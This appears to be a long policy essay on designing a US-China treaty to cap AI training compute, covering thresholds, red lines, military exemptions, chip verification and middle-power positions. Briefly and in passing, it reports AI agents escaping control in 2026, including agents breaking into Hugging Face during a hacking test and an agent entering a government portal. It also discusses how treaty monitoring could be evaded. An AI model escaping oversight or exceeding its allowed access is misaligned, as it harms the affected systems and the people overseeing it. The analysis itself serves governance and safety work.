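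A 1995 protocol banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently before such weapons came into general use. A state accused of breaking it can answer that its laser has another purpose, and the protocol does not ban research on blinding weapons. That may be good enough for lasers, but Scher and colleagues want a stricter rule for AI because they think even one superintelligence would be too many, including one built by accident.

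A test score is more precise and closer to what governments fear. It can also separate models sharply, as the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy hacking test did. The institute had expected that test to last until 2027, but a treaty that relied on it would already need a new test.

Tests also can't be run until a model exists, so by the time a model fails, its developer has already built what the treaty forbids, and somebody may have copied it. Scores depend on the tester's effort too. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that improvements after training, such as better instructions and access to tools, can add as much ability as 5 to 30 times more training compute. A model that passes could therefore cross the line months later without any change to its original training run. Test questions also need to be secret, because developers can train a model on questions they have seen, but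 a government will not trust a rival's test that it is not allowed to read.

Both sides can apply a FLOP limit before anything dangerous exists, because a developer can calculate a training run's total in advance. That leaves arguments over how to count the operations. Chips can calculate with more or fewer digits, and an operation on a 32-bit number is more work than one on an 8-bit number. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot get under the limit by changing the number format. If the conversion goes by the number of bits, a run of 8×10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers counts as 1.6×10^24. A run of 1.5×10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers counts in full, although conversion would have halved it.

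The draft has another gap because it defines training as computation that adjusts a model's parameters. Under that definition, a developer could spend a huge amount of compute having an older model write training examples, and none of it would count. The European Union's AI Act does count the compute used to produce such synthetic data.

Some acts are more clearly defined than any of these. A company has either published a model's weights or it hasn't, and everyone can see which. An agreement against terrorist misuse could use that difference of kind, although the parties would still need words, a test or a number to specify which models companies must not publish.

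### From 10^22 to 10^26

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also most want to prevent superintelligence, which governments could not safely wait until after training to discover. The table compares the three limits in their draft with the reporting thresholds that governments have adopted.

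| Training compute | Where it comes from | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Developers must report the run in advance and get it approved |
| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Ban on further training of models that existed before the agreement |
| 10^23 FLOP | President Biden's 2023 order, revoked in 2025 | Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences |
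| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Ban on new training runs |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, and extra duties apply |
| 10^26 FLOP | President Biden's 2023 order, revoked in 2025 | Developers had to report other models |

At the price per FLOP of the largest known runs, the chip time for 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million. Existing models have a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could try to limit how much anyone improves them.

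Monitoring would start at 10^22 operations because a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that by accident. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about a week at full speed to reach it and about two years to reach 10^24. Above 10^22, developers would have to show the agreement's technical staff their code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

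The government thresholds allow training but add obligations. Above 10^25, a European company has to assess and reduce risks, test its model and report serious incidents. The draft's ban on training begins at a tenth of that level.

Even so, the existing numbers may influence where a ban's threshold is set. Schelling compares ready-made rules to a standard contract for a house, which makes agreement easier by leaving less to argue about. According to Pistillo and colleagues, at least two earlier campaigns for a moratorium also chose 10^24, while another group proposed a ban at 10^26. Every figure in the table is a power of ten. There is no scientific reason for that, but a negotiator who proposed 10^25 probably wouldn't have to explain the choice, as one who proposed 3.7×10^24 would.

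However, a focal point works because it stays fixed, but a FLOP limit has to change over time. In early 2025, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 has since used about five times that much. Larger training runs create pressure to raise the limit, while better algorithms create pressure to lower it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in a little over four years. Each time the limit changed, one side could again ask why it should be set there.

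Scher and colleagues try to slow this drift by restricting research. The head of their proposed technical body could also change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could restore the old limit by blocking approval.

### Red lines from the experts

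Scientists have mostly drawn their lines in words. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, met in Beijing and agreed on five such lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, take actions to gain undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The signatories included three winners of computing's Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

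The list covers four of the five dangers that might justify a cap, leaving out only superintelligence, and shows that experts from both countries can sign the same statement. It is less help to an inspector, because whoever applies it must make the hard decision about what words such as "undue", "substantial" and "seriously" mean in practice. A developer would break the rule on power only after something had gone wrong, because that rule concerns what a system does. The rules on copying and cyberattacks concern what a system is able to do, which a test might reveal earlier.

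In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly's high-level meetings, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The call left governments to choose the lines, but its organisers offered examples, some about what AI systems can do and others about how people use them. By early December 2026 the talks between Washington and Beijing had produced no such agreement, with the possible exception of the spoken pledge on military decisions.

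### Drafting a ban on automated AI research

It is hard to turn a red line into a treaty. The simplest clause for preventing automated AI research would be "No party shall permit an AI system to carry out AI research." Every leading developer would be in breach on the first day, because AI already writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic. The clause would also apply to a hospital that used an AI assistant to improve its scan-reading software.

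The drafters might therefore add "without meaningful human direction". A company could then comply by having an employee approve each experiment, even if the employee approves 500 a day and understands few of them. The Beijing scientists' rule against self-improvement has the same gap, since it allows any self-improvement that people approve. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude "leads" would not solve this, because a rival government would be unlikely to accept a company's own judgement of what leading means.

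Limiting a measurable effect looks more promising. The clause could forbid any party to let AI more than double the pace of AI progress, which is close to the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. But METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.9 times, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could be on either side of the line. The seismologists could check their formula by setting off a bomb of known size, but nobody can check METR's estimate by rerunning Anthropic's past year without AI.

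Scher and colleagues' Article VIII restricts certain research whether people or machines do it. This includes research on better methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its abilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs, as well as research on more efficient chips and ways of training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, stays legal.

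This closes the loophole about human approval but opens others. Researchers seldom know before an experiment whether it will bring a dramatic saving, and many large savings are the sum of small ones. A faster way to train a medical model may also work just as well on a general one. Scher and colleagues would leave such cases to a body that sorts research into monitored and prohibited kinds and updates the list, much as American officials decide which nuclear information is secret.

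They would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The plan is reasonable while people do the research, but it weakens as AI takes over the work, which is when the ban would matter most, because auditors cannot interview employees about experiments that AI designed.

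The last resort is to express the aim as a limit on compute again. The draft's limits apply to each run, so a laboratory could still learn a great deal from many small ones. Sixteen H100s could finish an experiment of 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours and repeat it nearly 500 times a year, without any single run coming near the monitoring threshold. A yearly limit on the total compute each organisation uses for experiments would stop that. But inspectors would have to add up thousands of small jobs, and the chip activity of an AI system that plans experiments and writes code looks like that of one answering customers' questions.

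The clause inspectors could best enforce is therefore a yearly limit on compute for experiments on general-purpose AI. The limit would restrict even a laboratory that used no AI assistants, and a laboratory with excellent assistants could get far more from the same amount of compute. Two governments could want to prevent automated research for the same reason and still object to this clause, because each would have to give up much of its ordinary research to stop the automated kind.

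### Signatures and enforcement

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues worked out what such a ban would require, including how many chips a person may own. Governments that adopted their draft would have to accept inspectors, lost products and a numerical limit that may turn out to be wrong, which is much more than signing the statement required.

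Vague wording also lets signatories mean different things. Beijing might accept a promise to prevent AI from escaping control because it has careless American companies in mind, while Washington is thinking of Chinese ones. The disagreement would surface in the first dispute. Precise wording exposes it earlier, during negotiations, where it may prevent any agreement. Precise wording also gives a reluctant government a way to stall. Schelling notes that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome can look for several definitions of every term until nobody can see that outcome clearly.

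The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty puts its main promises in a short text, and each state settles the details of its inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues expect an AI agreement to do something similar, with definitions and monitoring methods in annexes that specialists can revise.

A legal rule also needs to link the promise to the number. In the draft, anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove it. The EU's law also uses a presumption but lets a company argue that its model is an exception. A cap between rivals would be safer without that option, because the company's own government would be making the argument. A model trained below the limit could still turn out to be dangerous, so it should not be presumed safe, and an agreement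 could let either side demand tests when it had evidence of danger.

The nuclear testing dispute suggests three further clauses. The parties could agree in advance how large a counting error they would overlook. They could let each other's inspectors watch a training run of known size, to learn how power use and chip activity correspond to FLOP before they have to interpret a suspicious case. And they could set the ban's threshold well below the scale they consider dangerous, so that a possible violation would lead to questions rather than sabotage.

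The hardest clause to write covers what happens when the governments cannot agree on a new limit. If the old limit stays in force, it allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve, and the side that benefits has no reason to negotiate. If the treaty lowers the limit automatically, say by half each year unless both sides vote to stop, the schedule becomes the line that both can recognise. A government that wanted larger models would then have to reopen negotiations and explain why such models were safe.

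## Exemptions for military and intelligence use

Negotiators who agreed on a limit and a schedule for lowering it would still have to decide whom it binds. Governments usually exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from the rules they write for civil technology, partly to protect secrets and partly to do things they forbid others to do. If they did the same with a compute cap, defence ministries could exceed the limit that binds companies.

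### What existing rules leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Negotiators settled the wording in the final stages of their talks, and the exclusion covers private companies as well as ministries, according to a post on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog. Recital 24, an explanatory passage, bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaty article that leaves national security to member states. A company cannot avoid the Act's rules by also selling a civil system to the military. An army may use a civil product, with or without changes, without following them, according to the copy of the recital published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

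The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States and the EU have signed, leaves out more. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes its national security clause as a "blanket exemption". According to the European Commission's proposal for a Council decision on the convention (2025), governments must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions when using that clause. The convention also excludes national defence entirely, as well as research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A similar research exemption in a treaty on training would leave almost nothing to limit, because every model is an unreleased research project during training.

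*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exemptions comparable to Europe's across its sample. The rules that apply to the military instead are often unpublished, so outsiders, including rival governments, cannot tell whether a rule exists.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them chips. The proposal deliberately excludes AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most frontier development happens, and thought that military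 arms control would be slower and harder. A civil system could also be used to test methods that might later apply to armed forces.

So far they have been right about where the risks appear first, since the publicly known escapes of 2026 involved companies' models. But their main means of enforcement, stopping products at customs, would not reach an exempt programme, because an intelligence agency's model may never go into a product.

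### Fuel for submarines

Nuclear law has an older exemption of this kind. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept inspections of the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A submarine reactor is neither a weapon nor a peaceful activity. Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement therefore lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection while using it for a permitted military purpose, such as fuelling a naval reactor.

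A state that withdraws nuclear material from inspection for military use must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the amount and composition of the material, promise not to make explosives from it, and return it to inspection when the military use ends. The agency can negotiate over timing and reports, but it has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it. No state appears to have used this exemption yet, though Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s before dropping the idea.

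The exemption came into dispute in September 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. One reactor holds hundreds of kilograms of it by outside estimates, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for a bomb. China argues that two nuclear-armed states are giving bomb material to a state without nuclear weapons, against the purpose of the treaty, and that all the agency's members should settle the terms. Australia replies that it will receive the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

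Many critics of AUKUS trust Australia but worry about which countries will follow it. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned that a state such as Iran could cite the precedent to move enriched uranium out of inspectors' sight. An exemption that one trusted country needs is available to every country that signs the same agreement.

The nuclear exemption is also milder than an AI exemption would be. It lets a state fuel submarines with uranium, which the treaty was not meant to prevent, while an exemption from a compute cap would let a state train the larger models that the cap was meant to prevent.

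### Testing each target

The harm from an exemption depends on where the danger comes from. A terrorist needs access to a model, so a closed state laboratory with vetted staff adds little risk. Suppose each state in the earlier game keeps one such laboratory, which carries a 1% chance of enabling an attack instead of 10%, while everybody else obeys the cap. Each state's expected payoff is then about −1.4, compared with −1 under a cap without exemptions and −1.8 with no cap.

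The exemption should depend on a laboratory's security, since a poorly secured army laboratory would be more dangerous than a well-secured civilian vaccine institute. It also need not protect state biological weapons programmes, which the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids.

A system that nobody can control is dangerous no matter who built it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and an intelligence agency would want to run many such tests, probably with the models' refusals switched off. Companies sometimes took months to disclose escapes. A secret agency would have even more reason to keep quiet, so no warning would be sent through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

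With the numbers for uncontrollable systems, a government that puts the risk at 10% would not use the exemption, because building alone would give it a payoff of −6.5 instead of −1. But a government that put its own risk below about 5% would use it. The exemption would therefore appeal most to the government most confident in its own engineers, and that government may have misjudged them.

Automated research and superintelligence offer a large prize, and an exemption would let a state pursue it legally. A state that used the exemption alone would expect 16 from automated research and 43 from superintelligence, compared with −1 if neither state used it. The chance of detection deterred both states from cheating in the earlier game, but it would not deter them here because using the exemption breaks no rule. Both would therefore use it, and each would get −20. That is worse than the −17 they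 would get with no treaty, because they would run the same risks, lose the civil benefits and still pay for monitoring.

A defence ministry could object that its laboratories would be safer than commercial ones. If military discipline cut the risk from 10% to 2%, a cap with an exemption that both states used would be worth about −5, much better than an open race. Guards and isolated networks make theft and some escapes less likely. They help less if the developers have misunderstood their model's goals, and secrecy leaves fewer outsiders to notice the mistake. Neither state could confirm that the other had cut its risk to 2%.

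For offensive cyber capabilities, the effect of an exemption depends on whether the threat is criminals or rival states. Governments could restrict what criminals get from commercial models and still exempt their own agencies. But a cap meant to protect rival states from each other's hackers would achieve little with that exemption, because those hackers work for the exempt agencies.

### Why outsiders could not see the boundary

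*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) observes that the gap between civil and military uses is unusually small for modern AI. Its list of military systems includes Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI demonstrated for planning and writing reports, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military counterpart. Both are adaptations of Llama, a family of models that Meta had released to the public. An inspector could not have told from the original training runs that the models would be adapted for two rival militaries.

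An exemption therefore has to rest on something other than the technology. Trager and colleagues define civil AI by who builds it in one place and by its application in another. A cap would need the first definition, because inspectors have to know whether a run is exempt before it starts, and a developer can change a model's application afterwards. But a government could use a contract to place its leading company's next run under a defence ministry and call it military.

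Uranium in a submarine stays in the reactor for decades, but a model trained under the exemption is a file that a company could later sell to civil customers or use to generate training examples for a smaller model that stays within the cap. A treaty could forbid both, but inspectors would then have to trace where a civil model's abilities came from.

The exemption would also make it harder to catch cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find undeclared clusters of AI chips, including satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply data centres, and inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors could also check the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. A well-guarded or underwater site might still escape notice. With a military exemption, a government could explain away even a site that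 inspectors found. If asked about a building on an army base that draws 50 megawatts, it could end the inquiry by replying that the building was military.

### Narrower exemptions

Negotiators could give armed forces something less than full freedom. Three arrangements would each protect a different part of military work.

| Arrangement | What the armed forces keep | What a rival learns | Main weakness |
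|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption for training, freedom of use | Any use of permitted models | That no large run is under way | Secret use can include AI research |
| Declared military quota | A fixed number of chips that nobody inspects | How many chips there are and where they went | Works only if the cap is high |
| Inspection that hides content | Secrecy about data, code and purpose | How the chips are connected and how busy they are | Much of the technology is unfinished |

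The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mostly follows the first arrangement. Each government promises not to carry out forbidden training runs itself and to stop its companies from doing so. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but not for armies. It permits lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other members may think special treatment unfair.

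The draft would still require an intelligence agency to show the treaty's staff its data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. An agency that wanted to train a model on intercepted Chinese messages could hardly agree to that. It could stay under 10^22, or negotiators could let secret runs go somewhat higher without review, though that would be less safe. If the treaty's staff could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

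Letting military and intelligence agencies use permitted models freely fits what the two governments have discussed so far, since their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding Bessent described in November 2026 both concern how armed forces use AI. This exemption would suit a cap on superintelligence, as long as no existing model could bring it about. It would be a poor fit for a rule on automated research, because an agency could run thousands of copies of a permitted model in a classified data centre to develop better training methods.

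A quota on military chips would work like the reporting rule for submarine fuel. Each state would declare how many chips its armed forces hold, and inspectors would count them on delivery but not enter the facilities afterward. The number of chips limits how much computation a training run can use in a given time. One Nvidia H100 at full speed performs about 3×10^22 operations a year, so 3,200 of them could not exceed 10^26 FLOP in a year, however they were used. A run could last longer than a year, so cautious negotiators would allow fewer chips.

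At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives 32 chips, which no major army would accept. Quotas therefore suit a freeze near today's largest runs but are useless under a low cap. A quota of 3,200 chips would also leave room for research, since it allows about 100,000 experiments a year at 10^21 FLOP each.

### Checking the chips without reading the work

Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering questions in text exchange much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using that difference. Inspectors would confirm that chips sat in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The army could run existing models on them, and inspectors would need to see the cables but no code. One group working alone for a year could still reach about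 4×10^24 FLOP, so this method fits a high cap better than a low one. Better techniques for training over slow connections would weaken it further.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Even that could be sensitive at a military site, where a sudden rise in activity might reveal preparations for an operation. An agency might therefore want to report only monthly totals.

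Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each chip to check its work against what the owner declared. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for testing in under two years and then added to existing chips. Armed forces would want to know what else the processor could do. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues mention devices that would let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely if it could not confirm compliance. Armed forces are unlikely to want such a device in computers they need during a war, even though the council could act only if their own government agreed.

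Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. That is difficult for commercial work and probably impossible for classified work, because the owner would have to hand the work over to the inspectors.

### Would a great power let inspectors in?

The strongest practical objection is that no great power would let a rival inspect its secret facilities, even if the inspectors promised not to look at certain things, because inspections can also help an attacker. The five recognised nuclear powers never accepted the full inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its other members, and they exclude their naval fuel from inspection. The United States and China might similarly exempt their military and intelligence facilities from inspections under a cap on AI training.

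Great powers have accepted less intrusive checks. Inspectors under the INF Treaty watched factories from outside and could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, goes further by letting members request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, including military sites. The host may cover equipment and log off its computers. No member seems ever to have requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how a great power would react.

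Scher and colleagues model their surprise inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials from other members could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the governing council would first have to approve each inspection, and the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The veto makes it easier for a great power to sign the draft, but it also makes the draft much less useful against a great power.

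After a veto, the other side could still rely on satellites, spies and defectors. The draft offers asylum to people who report violations, which matters most for work inside military sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the cap were high, inspectors might therefore need access to only a handful of secret sites. Governments could also build their secret AI data centres away from submarine bases and missile bunkers, so that visiting inspectors would not see the bases or bunkers.

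The best reply to the objection is that a government accepting a training limit now would mostly be restricting its companies. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, and armed forces still depend heavily on models that companies train. Once a government had built a classified data centre for training frontier models, it would have a facility to protect, officials whose careers depended on it, and a reason to believe that its rival had built one too.

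## What states without frontier AI would want capped

Most governments have no classified training centre to hide from inspectors and no frontier model to give up, but other countries' AI could still harm them. In June 2026 an American company's AI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. A much larger accident, or a decisive victory by the United States or China, would affect every country. These states have little chance of winning the race, so they would lose less than the leaders from a cap on superintelligence or automated AI research. But they also want useful AI, and many fear that a cap would keep them dependent on the countries that already have it.

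### What a bystander has at stake

Suppose the earlier game includes a third state with no AI programme of its own. If both leaders race to superintelligence and each programme has a 10% risk of catastrophe, the third state faces the same 19% chance of losing 100 as they do. If it also gets the same civil benefit of 2 by buying access to the new models, a race is worth −17 to it and a cap is worth about 0.

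Unlike the leaders, a bystander state without frontier AI has no prize to win. A leader wants to break the cap unless it thinks the risk is above about 39%, while the bystander wants everyone to keep the cap once the risk is above about 1%.

The bystander's threshold depends on how much it expects to gain from better models. A country with few doctors and teachers might expect a benefit of 10. It would then want a cap on superintelligence only if the risk were above about 5%. For a cap aimed at terrorists, where a catastrophe is a loss of 20, the threshold would be about 29%. A country that expected the leaders to deny it their new models would gain nothing from a race, so it should favour a cap at any level of risk. How Washington treats its AI customers therefore affects how many governments would support a cap.

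The level of the cap matters too. A limit near the size of today's largest training runs would restrict these states very little, since none of them trains models that large. The limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would stop them from training models that cost about $1 million in chip time. American companies could still sell existing models trained with several hundred times as much compute.

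### What governments have asked for

The closest thing to a common position is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on September 21. Its 22 original signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

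The text does not specify where the thresholds should be or what the states should do once they have met, and it contains no limit on training. It does state that safety measures should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Nine more countries signed soon afterwards. In late October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a trial system for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do (The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*).

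Governments put capacity-building ahead of safety at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum that met in Geneva in July. Capacity-building means the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Governments were the only group to put it first, and most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, and the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand.

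UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found growing agreement: AI's promise for development, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights, and the need for international cooperation. None of them concerns the size of training runs.

These priorities may reflect inexperience with the question more than a decision against a cap. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, write that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific are struggling to keep up with foreign AI and have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. Regulators who cannot evaluate frontier models would also struggle to judge which ones are too dangerous.

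Governments were more explicit at the UN General Assembly in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their positions. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation in advance. Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, and Barbados wanted every state to help write the rules.

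Dar's position comes closest to conditional support for a slowdown. It would allow one if the countries that slowed down did not also decide who could use existing AI.

### Allies, suppliers, developing countries and buyers

America's allies depend on its AI and usually on its armed forces. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how quickly they can lose access to that AI. Less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, Washington ordered the company to cut off all foreign users. Washington later lifted the order.

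Within days, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). They were asking for a share of frontier AI rather than a halt to it. Allies that rely on American protection may also dislike a cap that lets China catch up. They could more easily support measures against terrorists and runaway agents, because those measures would leave the American lead intact.

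Countries whose companies make chips and chip-making machines earn money from the AI race. These companies include Taiwan's TSMC, the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the South Korean companies that make much of the memory. A cap on training would not end this business, since companies also need chips to run models. But it would probably reduce orders, especially if the treaty restricted research and large data centres too. States that host data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would also worry about losing business.

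Large developing countries care most about access to AI. GCSP notes that India and much of the Global South judge AI rules by who can use frontier models and on what terms. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that each nation had a right to develop its own models. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa linked AI to the minerals they export.

Countries without frontier AI have a reason to object to limits on publishing model weights, even though such limits would suit both Washington and Beijing as a measure against terrorists. Open models are the only kind of advanced AI that no foreign government can switch off. A poor country might therefore accept a cap on superintelligence more readily than a ban on releasing open models, which it can already use.

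Some states gain by buying from both the United States and China. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian newspaper commentary, argues that US-Chinese competition for markets gives India leverage. Pakistan backs a China-led initiative for AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contends that middle powers can preserve this choice only by acting together.

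A cap on the size of training runs would still let the two powers compete for customers. A plan like the AI Futures Project's, in which the two powers jointly control the supply of new chips, would turn two rival sellers into one. So a state that buys from them could want the cap but oppose joint control of chips as the way to enforce it.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Singapore and nine other countries signed the US-led supply-chain declaration on November 15, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). The next day the US Commerce Department put Singapore on a list of five countries that need licences for advanced American chips because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The others are Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil.

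The department mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not buy. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or any of about two dozen other restricted places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

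At the speeds large training runs usually reach, 750 of these chips perform about 10^25 operations in a year, one-fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. The United States has therefore put a rough ceiling on what a Chinese company can train at one foreign site without American approval, and it did not need any host country's agreement. The ceiling is not a true cap, because it applies only to Chinese companies and a customer could rent chips at several unconnected sites.

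The restrictions also apply after the chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need permission for chips it already has if it starts serving a restricted customer. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the seller must assume the worst, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

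In the five listed countries, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licences if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The department invited comments for 60 days, but only after the rule had taken effect.

About 40 countries already needed licences before the change, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The same rule abolished the Biden administration's system of country tiers, which Washington had announced in January 2025 but never enforced. Governments planning a data centre have seen American policy change twice in two years without having a vote in either decision. Many would suspect that a treaty run from Washington and Beijing would treat them the same way.

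### Are two signatures enough?

The chip rule also supports the view that only the United States and China need to sign a cap. American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, and American law can reach American chips in other countries. Two governments can also negotiate and adjust a limit faster than 163 delegations can. Scher and colleagues keep their governing council small for this reason, although they would let it add states with "specific leverage over AI development".

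But training could move abroad. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at a third of full speed could exceed 10^26 FLOP in a year while drawing only about 12 megawatts. If Washington and Beijing capped training at that level, investors could finance such a run in a country outside the treaty, and researchers who disliked the cap could move there. Washington could refuse to sell the host more chips, but it could not easily remove the ones already there.

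Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement signed by two countries would gain a couple of years, and other countries would have to join within that time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 do now, and many more countries could host the training run.

The number of countries needed also depends on which danger the deal covers. A cap on superintelligence could start with the few states that have very large data centres. A deal against terrorists needs almost every country with a capable developer or a DNA supplier, because an attacker needs only one careless source. The same is true of runaway agents once many countries can build them. So the danger governments agree on most easily may require the most countries to sign.

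### Could the others force a cap?

Middle powers could also try to impose limits on the leaders. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members, whose economies together are about as large as America's. AI companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, so they could hardly ignore a market that size.

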